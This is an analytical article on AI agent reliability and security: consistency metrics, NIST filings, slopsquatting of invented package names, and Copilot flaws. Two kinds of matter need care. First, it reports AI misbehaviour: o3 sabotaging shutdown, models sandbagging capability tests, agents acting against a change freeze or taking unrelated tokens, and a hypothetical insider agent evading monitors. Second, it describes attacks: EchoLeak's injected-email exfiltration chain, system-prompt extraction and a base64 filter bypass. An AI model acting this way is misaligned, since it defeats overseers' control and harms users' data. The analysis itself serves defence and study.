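Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability again improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Most models handled tool failures and changes in data format well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions, which is odd because a failed tool seems the harder problem. Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors. Smaller models were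 often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways. Recent models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was making incorrect charges and refunds.

In its filing, Princeton University says that a coding assistant that fails on 10% of tasks can still be useful if a programmer reviews its suggestions, but an unattended agent with the same failure rate may be unacceptable. It expects unattended work in critical infrastructure to require between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability, and says that no current agent comes close.

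The study's tests are also far too small to confirm such a figure. Five runs of 165 tasks make 825 attempts. If an agent passed them all, we could only conclude, by a common rule of thumb, that its failure rate was below about 0.4%. Even this limit is optimistic, because five attempts at one task provide less information than attempts at five different tasks. Confirming 99.999% would take about 300,000 varied tasks without a failure.

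### Two agents with 80% accuracy

Suppose agent A always passes the same four fifths of its tasks and always fails the rest, while agent B passes every task with probability 0.8. A benchmark that runs each task once gives both agents about 80%. To tell them apart, the tester has to repeat the tasks. If p is the probability that an agent passes a particular task, and its runs are independent, then

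chance of passing all k runs = p^k, averaged over the tasks.

For agent A, p is 1 on 80% of tasks and 0 on the others, so the average stays at 80% however often the tester repeats them. For agent B it is 0.8^k, which is 33% for five runs. The chance of passing at least once in k runs behaves in the opposite way:

| Runs per task | A passes all | B passes all | A passes at least once | B passes at least once |
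|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 64% | 80% | 96% |
| 5 | 80% | 33% | 80% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 80% | 11% | 80% | over 99.9% |

Agent B is better for a programmer who can check each result and try again, because it will eventually solve nearly everything. An airline that has to treat customers equally and can't take back refunds would be better off with agent A. The airline could find out which requests agent A gets wrong and send those to its staff.

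Rabanser and colleagues also give each task a consistency score. If the agent passes a share p̂ of its runs on a task, the score is (2p̂ − 1)². The agent's outcome consistency is the average score over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent passes all or none of them, 0.36 if it passes one or four, and 0.04 if it passes two or three.

The formula in the February preprint was wrong because it gave the same value to every task with mixed results, so four passes in five looked no more consistent than three in five. This happens when a score compares the spread of the results with the largest spread possible at the same pass rate, since pass-or-fail results with a given pass rate can have only one spread. The ICML version compares the spread with the largest possible at any pass rate, which occurs when half the runs pass. Four readers had spotted the mistake. The corrected version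 still shows that agents are inconsistent.

Even the corrected score is too high for an erratic agent when there are few runs. Agent A scores 1. Agent B would score 0.36 with thousands of runs per task, but with five it scores about 0.49 on average, because it passes all five runs on a third of the tasks by luck and looks perfectly consistent on those. With five runs, an agent that passes each task with probability one half averages 0.2 instead of 0. A score of 1 doesn't necessarily mean that an agent performs well, since an agent that fails every task on every run also gets it.

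### Testing the claim that unreliability is a vulnerability

The best argument for the Princeton position is that people can exploit inconsistency without technical skill. Suppose the airline's rules don't entitle the customer in the example to a refund, but the agent still approves three requests in five. A customer who asks up to three times has a 94% chance of getting the money. He needs no hidden instructions and may not realise he is exploiting anything.

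Ordinary tests can also expose a weakness before an attacker finds it. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that skips the identity check because the caller has already mentioned a booking number. The caller is the account holder, so nothing goes wrong and the agent passes an accuracy test. But a test for rule violations would record the skipped check, which a stranger could exploit by guessing a booking number.

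Established security practice also supports the wider definition. NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, covers human error, structural failure and natural disasters as well as hostile attacks. If a flood in a server room is a security concern, it is hard to see why an agent that wipes the same server shouldn't be. The Princeton researchers say the catalogue addresses adversarial security, but its actual scope supports their case better than that description does.

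The study is much weaker as evidence about attackers, because it leaves them out. The failures it examines occur at random, and its rewordings keep the meaning of the request, whereas an attacker wants to change the meaning and will keep whichever wording works. An agent that obeyed a planted instruction on every run would be perfectly consistent but still insecure. Princeton University also tells companies not to assume that more capable models are more secure. That may be sound advice, but the study only shows that more capable models aren't much more reliable.

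Consistency can even help an attacker, who can reuse any request that agent A always mishandles. Agent B has no such request, but an attacker who tries any request five times has a 67% chance that agent B mishandles it at least once. Which agent is harder to defend depends on whether the owner finds the requests agent A mishandles before an attacker does, and whether the owner can limit repeated attempts on agent B.

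The filing also says that industries such as aviation and nuclear power treat failures without an attacker as security concerns. However, the standards it cites are safety standards, which it describes as coming from safety-critical engineering. They show that these industries test for accidental failures, but not that they call this security. Existing safety rules had not been enough to make medical device manufacturers think about attackers.

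A wider definition could also take effort away from defending against attacks, and the filing by Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and a browser agent, shows how broad the definition can become. Four researchers from Perplexity and Purdue University adapted the filing into a paper, *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They agree with Princeton that confidentiality, integrity and availability can suffer without an attacker. For instance, a recovery mechanism may repeat an action that already went through, or an agent may store a wrong fact in its memory and base later decisions on it.

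Their idea of integrity is very broad, though. An agent can violate it just by doing a task poorly, such as buying from one vendor when another sells the same quality for less. On that reading, almost any mistake by an agent is a security problem. A company whose agents complete 10,000 tasks a day at 90% accuracy would have 1,000 failures to investigate each day, and its security staff could easily miss the one an intruder caused.

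Li and colleagues recognise that failures can happen without an attacker, but most of their discussion of defences is about prompt injection. Some of those defences don't prevent errors that happen without an attacker, and they can cause new ones. For example, a detector can flag far more harmless inputs than attacks, because attacks are so rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless inputs. Out of a million inputs, it flags 99 attacks and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. If the agent discards everything the detector flags, it loses about 10,000 legitimate emails or web pages, so the security measure has caused a reliability problem.

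Other defences work against both kinds of failure. Li and colleagues want at least one deterministic layer, meaning ordinary code that applies fixed rules outside the model, as a database server does with access rights. They suggest lists of permitted tools, limits on how many files an agent can delete or how much money it can move in a given time, and checks on the details of a command before it runs. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and the software companies Elastic and CrowdStrike also asked for such a layer in their filings. Two other respondents, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cite attacks that adapted to the defences and got past them in over 90% of attempts.

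The dispute over the definition therefore matters less for such controls than for testing. A company can build one set of limits for both problems, but it has to choose whether its testers repeat ordinary requests or invent hostile ones. Judging by the filings, testing currently seems to focus more on attacks, so ordinary failures are more likely to go untested. The Princeton claim is right about rules that an agent has to enforce, because somebody can profit each time the agent fails to enforce them. But it is too broad, because it also covers failures that nobody could profit from and that harm no data or service, such as a badly formatted answer.

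An airline that uses an LLM agent to handle refunds could start with reliability or security. A reliability team would submit each kind of request several times, with different wording, to find out which rules the agent applies unevenly. These tests would miss a customer who hides an instruction to the agent in a complaint letter. A security team would leave the final decision to ordinary code, which would check the booking, the customer's identity and the amount before any money moves. These checks would stop an improper refund whether the agent applied the rules inconsistently or followed a hidden instruction. They wouldn't help customers who are owed a refund and don't get one, because the code only runs when the agent tries to pay.

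### When the agent itself is the insider

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, stays closer to NIST's own examples of uncompromised models. In *NIST RFI Response*, written for the institute, Mallah (2026) warns of a "synthetic insider threat", an agent that uses its legitimate access to pursue objectives its owner doesn't share. Defences at the edge of the network don't react because the access is authorised. The agent can also gather data and credentials in small steps, none of which breaks a rule.

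An agent that approves refunds unevenly doesn't try to hide its mistakes, but Mallah argues that a capable agent could work out how its owner monitors it and stay below the threshold for an alarm, using the same skills that make it useful in a complicated organisation. Neither danger involves an outside attacker. As evidence that such evasion is possible, he cites tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs, and other research in which models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. These were structured tests, so the results are weak evidence of how often an agent would do this in ordinary work.

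Mallah's argument undermines the testing that Princeton recommends. Repeated runs can estimate a failure rate only if the agent behaves in the test as it does at work. If it can recognise a test and behaves better there, 3,000 clean results don't measure its failure rate at work. Mallah therefore wants to observe agents covertly, for long periods and under realistic conditions, to see whether they collect more credentials than their task needs or try to leave behind something that would survive a shutdown. The same monitoring might have caught the PocketOS agent when it picked up a token from an unrelated file.

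Mallah also wants deterministic controls outside the model to come first. He reasons that a model supervising another might be deceived by it, while a fixed rule can't be deceived because it doesn't reason. But a fixed rule lets through every action on the permitted list, and those are the actions his insider would use. His other proposals help by making permissions expire unless somebody renews them and by requiring a person to approve any action that can't be undone.

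Li and colleagues point out that people who see too many approval requests start approving them without reading. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions keeps the number down, provided the company can tell which actions those are. Mallah notes that restoring an earlier version of the system cannot recall a sent message or reverse a settled payment. He concludes that having agents take fewer irreversible actions is easier than building better ways to undo them. That holds for accidents too. The Princeton University filing also treats undo mechanisms as critical where no human checks the agent's work.

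The two filings differ on monitors that can stop an agent. Mallah says a monitor that can only alert a person is inadequate because agents act faster than people respond, so it must be able to shut them down. If real threats are rare, most of its alarms will be false, and each false alarm will interrupt a service somebody depends on. The Princeton researchers list automatic warning signals, such as a sudden change in how often an agent calls its tools, among the problems that still need research. That suggests starting with shutdown powers only where an interruption would do little harm compared with the harm it might prevent.

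### Incident definitions that assume an intruder

Anthropic and Microsoft raised a narrower problem. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, both companies told NIST that the definitions of an incident in the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) and in SP 800-61, NIST's guide to handling incidents, don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm.

Under FISMA, an event is an incident if it endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information without lawful authority. An event is also an incident if it violates, or is about to violate, the law or an organisation's rules on security and acceptable use. An intruder who deletes a database clearly meets this definition. The Replit agent, which changed a live database despite its owner's instruction to freeze changes, might meet it if that instruction counts as one of those rules.

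An airline's AI agent might confuse two passengers and cancel the wrong one's flight. If the agent had permission to cancel bookings, it may have broken no security rule, so a strict reader could conclude that there was no incident, even though the passenger has lost her seat and the airline's records are wrong. If the airline required agents to match two pieces of identification before cancelling, the same mistake would count as an incident. Whether the mistake is recorded therefore depends on how carefully the airline wrote its policies.

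Changing the definition would affect which events organisations investigate and report, so it matters more in practice than the argument over whether unreliability is a "vulnerability". A definition based on the damage would include the cancelled flight. It would need a separate entry for the cause, and a minimum level of harm to keep minor errors from obscuring the serious cases. Princeton University proposes part of this, asking that reports state which dimension of reliability failed, for instance whether the agent was inconsistent or had misjudged its own confidence.

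The Princeton researchers and Mallah disagree about how to get companies to report agent failures. The Princeton researchers point to aviation's anonymous reporting system, which they credit with enormous improvements in safety. Mallah thinks voluntary reporting will always be incomplete because companies have reasons to keep quiet, and he wants reporting to be mandatory above a certain level of capability or scale. Companies may describe failures more frankly in an anonymous system, but the system can't show how common those failures are if most companies don't report. Mandatory reporting would give a better count if companies agreed on what to count.

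### NIST's summary and the European rule

NIST published its summary of the responses later in 2026 as report AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin et al., 2026). According to the report, respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats, that worries about these threats hold back adoption, and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. They asked the government for practical guidance, help with sharing information, and support for standards. People on either side of the argument about ordinary errors could agree with all of this.

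The idea that agents can be a security problem without an attacker has some support in policy circles. The America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* lists "misbehaviors" by agents as one of three main challenges, alongside poisoning and hijacking. Like the wording of NIST's request, that term could cover anything from an agent that schemes to one that makes mistakes.

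Whether NIST counts errors without an attacker as security will matter if it turns the responses into a standard. Wallsten and Oh Lam point out that voluntary standards rarely stay voluntary in practice, since courts may use them to judge whether a company took reasonable care, and insurers and government buyers may require them. If a standard on agent security included repeated testing on ordinary tasks, a vendor that had skipped those tests would find it harder to blame a failure on bad luck. A vendor could fully follow a standard that covered only attacks and still sell an agent that cancels the wrong flights.

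The European Union's AI Act requires both reliability and security. Under Article 15, high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in all three throughout their life. Robustness includes resilience to errors and faults, while cybersecurity concerns outsiders who try to exploit a system's weaknesses. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

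## Invented software package names that attackers can register

Some errors by language models are nearly harmless until an attacker prepares for them. Most programs depend on packages, bundles of ready-made code that programmers download from a public registry, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A single install command downloads the named package and can immediately run code from it. A model writing code generates package names as it does any other text, by picking likely continuations, and sometimes it names a package that doesn't exist. One invented name, react-codeshift, blends the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

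If nobody has registered the invented name, the install command fails, and the programmer looks for the right package. But anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads (Churilov, 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*). An attacker can ask popular models thousands of programming questions, note which of the suggested packages don't exist, and publish malicious packages under those names. When a model next suggests one of them, the install command works and runs the attacker's code. The attacker never has to contact the programmer or the company that made the model. Churilov estimates that querying five models for his study cost about $1,160, and uploading a package is free.

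Security researchers call registering these invented names slopsquatting. According to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), the word came from a conversation in April 2025 about the registries' logs of failed requests. These logs could show which missing packages people try to install, and so which invented names would be most valuable to an attacker.

### How often models invent names

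Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) measured how often models invent package names in *We Have a Package for You!*, presented at USENIX Security in 2025. They gave 16 models programming questions from Stack Overflow and tasks that another model had written from descriptions of popular packages, which produced 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Only 7% of the output contained install commands, so the researchers also asked each model which packages were needed, once with the code and once with the original question. They looked up every name in lists of all packages on the Python and JavaScript registries.

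Of the 2.23 million package names the models generated, 19.7% didn't exist. These included 205,474 different names. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of their package names and open models invented 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%.

The researchers also tested whether models repeat their invented names by taking 500 prompts that had produced one and running each ten more times. The same name reappeared all ten times in 43% of cases and never reappeared in 39%, so most of the names were either nearly certain to recur or one-offs. The test covered four models and only Python, and every prompt had already produced an invented name once, so the percentages don't describe programming questions in general. Restricting the models to their more probable words didn't help. That makes sense for a name that recurs every time, because the wrong name is then the most probable continuation.

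Churilov put the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026:

| Model | Invented share of package names | Share of answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate in one column and the lowest in the other, largely because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. The open model, DeepSeek, is no longer much worse than the commercial ones. But none of the five has a lower rate than GPT-4 Turbo had in 2024.

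The comparison between years is rough. Churilov took names from both install commands and import statements, whereas Spracklen and colleagues avoided import statements because a package can go by a different name inside a program. For this reason, Churilov counted some correct import statements as inventions in earlier versions of his paper. In the November 2026 version, he removed the ones he could identify and checked the remaining names against the live registries, which lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The paper is still a single-author preprint. The prompts had been public since January 2025, so the models may have been trained on them. He also didn't test agents that can look packages up before naming them.

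Smaller models still invent package names much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that eight models, some of them very small, invented 24.7% of their Python package names on average.

### Demonstrations and attacks

Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, showed that programmers install such packages. He published an empty package on PyPI under the name huggingface-cli, which models kept giving in place of the real huggingface_hub. It was downloaded more than 30,000 times within three months, according to Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem* ("A fifth of the packages AI offers don't exist"). The security company Aikido says Alibaba had copied the command to install it into the instructions for one of its public projects.

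The invented package name react-codeshift spread without anyone planting it. The Hacker News' *Fake Python Spellchecker Packages on PyPI Delivered Hidden Remote Access Trojan* (2026) reports that 237 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub referred to it by January 2026. People had copied and translated files of instructions for AI agents without checking whether the package existed. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido registered the name before an attacker could. Agents were still trying to install it every day, according to Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Attacks* (2026), so the attack no longer depends on human carelessness. *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) describes how other researchers used invented names in July 2026 to run their own code through popular AI assistants.

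All of these were demonstrations or precautions. Real attackers have published malicious packages too, but it's harder to establish what part language models played. In October 2025 the company Koi Security described a campaign called PhantomRaven and linked its package names to slopsquatting. In August 2026 attackers put nearly 800 malicious packages on npm within 48 hours. Loupia (2026) reports in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* ("Nearly 800 malicious npm packages exploit AI hallucinations") that the packages installed a data stealer and a program for controlling the victim's computer remotely. Their names were plausible, like those that models invent, but a plausible name can also fool a person who is guessing, so the names alone don't prove that models led anyone to the packages.

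The evidence is better when researchers have seen a model suggest the exact name. Xygeni cites unused-imports, a malicious npm package whose name models produce in place of eslint-plugin-unused-imports. It still had about 233 downloads a week in early 2026, although npm had already placed it under a security hold. Churilov found that at least 23 of the names suggested by the models he tested had hosted malware before the registries removed it, and that someone registered one more with malware after his test. So attackers have certainly published malware under names that models suggest, but it is unknown how many victims got the name from a model.

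### Errors that repeat help both sides

Reliability and security teams both want fewer invented names. Suppose models prompt N installations a month, a share h of them name a package that didn't exist when the model was built, and attackers hold the names in a share c of those cases. Then

malicious installations per month = N · h · c,

if nobody checks the names. With a million installations, h at 4% and c at 1%, attackers get 400. Halving h halves this number, whether the team that does it is thinking about attackers or about programmers who waste time on broken code.

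The two teams' interests diverge over c, which depends on how predictable the invented names are. If a model invents package names 4,000 times in 100,000 answers, but always uses the same 40 names 100 times each, an attacker who registers ten of them catches 1,000 installations. If the model instead invented 4,000 different names once each, registering ten it had already used would catch almost no installations.

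The first model's inventions are, however, easier for its developer to fix. Replaying ordinary questions would soon turn up all 40 names, and correcting them would remove every invention. Nobody could list the 4,000 one-off names in advance. The first model would get full marks on the Princeton consistency measure if it gave the same wrong name on every run, but its safety depends on whether its developer or an attacker finds the errors first. The same is true of an agent that always mishandles the same requests.

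Churilov's data fall between these extremes. The five models he tested invented 2,282 different names between them. All five invented the same 104 of these, which account for 42% of the times a model invented a name. An attacker who registered one of the 104 could reach users of all five models. Churilov suggests that the models learned these names from the same tutorials and forum posts, in which people call a package by an informal name. If so, one company can't solve the problem by retraining its own model.

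The registries can use the same list. Churilov sent an earlier version of it to PyPI's security team, which reported that its existing rules left 41 of the Python names open to registration. The security company Socket judged that outsiders could register 12 of the 18 npm names. Blocking a few dozen names would take the registries very little work and protect users of every model, but it would do nothing about invented names that appear only once.

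Attackers don't seem to be rushing to register invented names so far. Churilov's list was public by mistake from April to November 2026, so he could compare published and unpublished names. Somebody registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% in both groups. The registered name from the published group led to an empty package. He can't tell how many of the other registrations came from attackers, since researchers also reserve names. The experiment was also small and could have reliably detected only a rise to about 10% or more.

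### Comparing the remedies

Spracklen and colleagues tried three ways to make models invent fewer names. With retrieval, a program searches a database built from the 20,000 most popular Python packages and adds the five most relevant entries to the prompt. In self-checking, the model judges whether its own suggestions are valid and tries again if it thinks they aren't. For further training, the researchers used the models' earlier answers with all the inventions removed. They measured the share of invented names for two open models:

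| Remedy | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Self-checking | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Retrieval | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Further training | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Training worked best but made the models worse at programming. DeepSeek's success rate on a standard set of coding problems fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's from 19.6% to 16.4%. Few programmers would accept a drop as large as DeepSeek's in exchange for fewer invented names. Self-checking hardly helped CodeLlama because the model tended to call every package valid. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* also finds that retrieval works well, cutting the average share of invented Python package names from 24.7% to 11.5%, though that is still about one name in nine.

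Looking up each package name in the registry catches invented names that nobody has registered, which are harmless. Once an attacker publishes a package under an invented name, the error becomes dangerous, and the check misses it because the name now exists. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes blocking invented names while the model is still writing. This could prevent many failed installations, but if the list of valid names is just a copy of the registry, it will include the attacker's package.

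Even without an attacker, a package that exists can be the wrong one. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up four names that researchers had given as examples of invented package names and found all four on PyPI. One was tabula, which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. The tabula package actually formats text tables and was last released in 2012, while the PDF tool is called tabula-py.

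The same weakness distorts measurements of reliability. A researcher who counts a name as invented only if it is missing from the registry will count an attacker's package as a correct answer, so the model's score improves as attackers register more names. Spracklen and colleagues acknowledge that their lists may already have contained such packages, which would make the true rate of invented names higher than they report. Churilov compares dates and still counts a name as invented if the package appeared only after the model had named it.

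Registering an invented name can also undermine training. Churilov describes a newer method by Spracklen and others that checks the registry to label names as real or invented, then trains the model to avoid the invented ones. If an attacker registers a name before this check, the method labels it as real.

A list of approved packages avoids this problem because a person or company must judge a package trustworthy before anyone can install it. This applies least privilege to installation. A package with an invented name can't be installed, even if an attacker has registered the name. Spracklen and colleagues agree that a list would work better than a registry check, but call it blunt and reactive because someone has to keep checking and updating it. A programmer who needs an unusual package has to wait for approval or find a way round the list.

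Approved packages can also turn malicious. On 21 October 2026, attackers got into the release process of LiteLLM, a genuine package with about 23 million downloads a week, and published a version that stole passwords and access keys. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the malicious version stayed on PyPI for less than two hours and that earlier versions were safe. A company would have been unaffected if it had approved an exact version rather than just the name, or if it waited a day before installing any new release.

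Waiting doesn't always help. The Hacker News describes an attacker who published three versions of a fake spellchecker with hidden malicious code that never ran, then added the trigger in a later version. It therefore also makes sense to install new packages in an isolated environment with no passwords or keys, so that there is little for malicious code to steal.

A reliability team would start by replaying ordinary programming questions, counting the invented names, and adding retrieval or training the model to avoid them. This would save programmers time and leave attackers fewer names to use. But if the team checked the names against the registry, its count would miss any that attackers had already registered. A security team would start by restricting programmers and agents to approved versions of approved packages. This would stop the attack even if the model kept inventing names, but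 the code would still call for packages that don't exist, and an unattended agent might get stuck on them.

For a company that uses a coding model, a list of approved packages is the better first step, because it works with any model and even for names nobody has thought of yet. Model developers can't control what their users install, so they have to make their models invent fewer package names. Many programmers who work alone have no approved list and depend on model developers and package registries.

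### How random errors limit resistance to chosen ones

An image classifier is a program that assigns labels to pictures. An adversarial example is a picture changed very slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Many researchers were surprised that such small changes were enough. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) apply a theorem that links errors that happen by chance with errors somebody can find deliberately. They argue that the changes are about as small as one should expect from the classifiers' mistakes on pictures with random noise added.

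A classifier treats a picture as a list of numbers. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each has 150,528 of them. Gaussian noise of size σ adds an independent random amount to every number, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Write μ for the share of noisy versions of a picture that the classifier gets wrong, and Φ(t) for the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below t. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 because 99% of values are below 2.33. If μ is less than one half, then

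median distance from a noisy picture to the nearest error ≤ σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ).

At an error rate of 1%, at least half of the noisy pictures are within 2.33σ of one that the classifier gets wrong. The noise typically moves a picture by σ times the square root of 150,528, or about 388σ, so a well-chosen change of 2.33σ is less than a hundredth as long as the random noise.

The reason is easiest to see if the errors all lie beyond a flat boundary. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can move a picture across it, and that part has standard deviation σ however many numbers the picture contains. If the boundary is 2.33σ from the original picture, the noise crosses it 1% of the time. Nearly all of the noise goes in other directions and makes no difference, whereas an attacker can put the whole change into the one direction that matters. The theorem also shows that a flat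 boundary is the best case for the defender, because the median distance to errors of any other shape with the same total probability is at most as large.

Reducing the error rate only slowly raises the limit on how far a classifier can be from its nearest errors. At one error in a million the limit is 4.75σ, so a classifier that is ten thousand times more reliable under noise can be at most about twice as far from them. That large gain in reliability would make little difference to an attacker.

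The theorem applies to any classifier, but only to noisy pictures, so Ford and colleagues had to rely on experiments for the original pictures. They searched for the nearest errors of several classifiers and found most of these errors at roughly the distances expected if the boundary were flat. One exception was a classifier trained to resist attacks on pictures of handwritten digits, which withstood small deliberate changes better but did not improve under random noise.

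The researchers also tested several published defences that others had already shown to be ineffective against attacks. None of them improved performance under random noise either. Testing with noise can expose a weak defence and is much easier than searching for the worst case, but passing the test doesn't prove that a defence is secure.

The numbers don't apply to language models. Text consists of separate words, so nobody can add a little Gaussian noise to a sentence or move it by 2.33σ. The theorem also needs a fixed measure of distance. Ford and colleagues assume that the right label stays the same after the change, but changing one word in a request can change the right answer. The analogy supports only a general expectation that if a model fails on some small share of ordinary rewordings, a deliberate search will probably find a failure close to many requests that the model normally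 handles well.

Slopsquatting doesn't require such a search for unusual wording. The model invents a package name in response to a programmer's ordinary question, and the attacker only registers a package under that name.

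## Microsoft Copilot: which flaws were counted as vulnerabilities

Microsoft decides which failures in Copilot, its family of AI assistants, count as security vulnerabilities. In 2025 and early 2026, it rated one flaw that allowed data theft as critical, rejected four reports from an engineer, and treated Copilot's failure to follow confidentiality labels as a fault in the service.

### EchoLeak

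When an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot a question about the company's work, it searches the emails and documents that employee can open, adds the relevant passages to the prompt, and has the model write an answer from them. Some of those emails come from strangers, since anyone can email an employee.

Researchers at Aim Security found that a single crafted email could make Copilot disclose data from its user's other messages and files. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes a chain of several bypasses, including getting past a Microsoft classifier that looks for injected instructions and a filter on links in Copilot's answers. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls this an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. The injected text makes the model look up private data and write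 it into the web address of a link, so following the link sends the data to the attacker's server. Usually the victim has to click the link. EchoLeak was a zero-click attack, meaning that it needed no action from the victim, because a program can request a web address by itself, as a browser does to show a picture.

Copilot failed to keep the stranger's email separate from everything else in the prompt. The employee was allowed to read all of it, so checking the employee's permissions would not have revealed a problem. The stranger was allowed to send an email, but not to have Copilot search the company's files for him. Aim's researchers call this an "LLM Scope Violation", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

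Microsoft rated the flaw critical. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports that it scored 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard severity scale, and that there was no evidence of malicious use. Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and published an advisory in June.

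### The four reports Microsoft turned down

John Russell, a cybersecurity engineer, also reported four flaws in Copilot, and Microsoft closed his cases. He used direct and indirect prompt injection to get Copilot to reveal its system prompt, according to the security company TecnetOne. He also found that Copilot would accept file types it normally blocks if he first encoded the files in base64, a way of writing any file as plain text. And he ran commands in Copilot's sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running code. According to the blog HackingPassion, Microsoft replied that the reports "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities".

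Microsoft said it had assessed the reports against its published criteria and found them out of scope, according to Mynavi News' *AIの脆弱性とは何か、Microsoftとセキュリティ研究者の間で論争に* (2026) ("What is an AI vulnerability? Microsoft and security researchers in dispute"), which relays reporting by the news site BleepingComputer. A report can be out of scope if nobody crossed a security boundary, the effect stays within the reporter's own environment, or the information revealed needs little protection.

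These reasons fit some of Russell's findings better than others. Microsoft's criteria explicitly exclude system prompt extraction, and a command that can't leave the sandbox harms nobody else. The upload bypass is harder to dismiss, because if Microsoft blocks a type of file for what it might do, re-encoding the file shouldn't get it through. But a person who uploads a blocked file to his own session hasn't harmed anyone yet, and Microsoft wants to see what the file can do next.

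Other researchers were divided over the upload bypass, according to Mynavi News. One shared Russell's view that it is a vulnerability. Others saw it as simply inadequate input checking. They didn't deny that this is a weakness, but thought it wrong to press for fixes one instance at a time. Mynavi News has some sympathy for both sides, since Microsoft's developers can't deal with every risk people point out.

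Microsoft's rule can exclude flaws that are dangerous in combination. EchoLeak, for example, worked by combining several bypasses. If a researcher had found only the link filter bypass and demonstrated it in her own session, on her own data, the rule would have put her report out of scope. An attacker can collect such bypasses until he has enough for an attack. Accepting all of them as vulnerabilities would overwhelm the security team with flaws, most of which will never form part of an attack. It would be more sensible to fix the easy ones anyway, because an upload filter that anyone can bypass is defective even if Microsoft doesn't class the bypass as a vulnerability.

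### Confidential emails, with no attacker

Companies can attach a sensitivity label such as "Confidential" to an email and set a data loss prevention policy to stop tools like Copilot from processing labelled material. In January 2026, Copilot was summarising labelled emails despite these policies. Customers reported the fault on 21 January, according to Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email*, and Microsoft tracked it as CW1226324. Computing's *Microsoft Copilot bug led to confidential emails being summarised* explains that an error in Microsoft's code let Copilot Chat read labelled messages in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders. Inboxes were unaffected, although TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* says Copilot could presumably still see incoming messages quoted in a sent reply.

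The model worked as usual, summarising the text it received. The mistake was in the ordinary code that should have withheld that text. Fixed rules outside the model looked like the best protection in the cases of the deleted databases, and they are much more predictable than a model. But programmers can get them wrong too, and a customer can't inspect the code on Microsoft's servers.

Microsoft stressed that nobody saw information they weren't authorised to see. Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) objects that this misses the reason for having labels. The objection is fair. A manager can read her own draft about redundancies, but her employer may want to keep it out of an AI tool, whose summary could lose the label and end up in a document she shares. Still, the fault didn't send confidential emails to strangers, so it was less serious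 than EchoLeak.

The two problems could also have combined. An attacker who injects instructions can steal only what Copilot can read, and for some weeks Copilot could read labelled mail that the policy should have kept from it. During that time, an attacker with another flaw like EchoLeak could have stolen that mail too.

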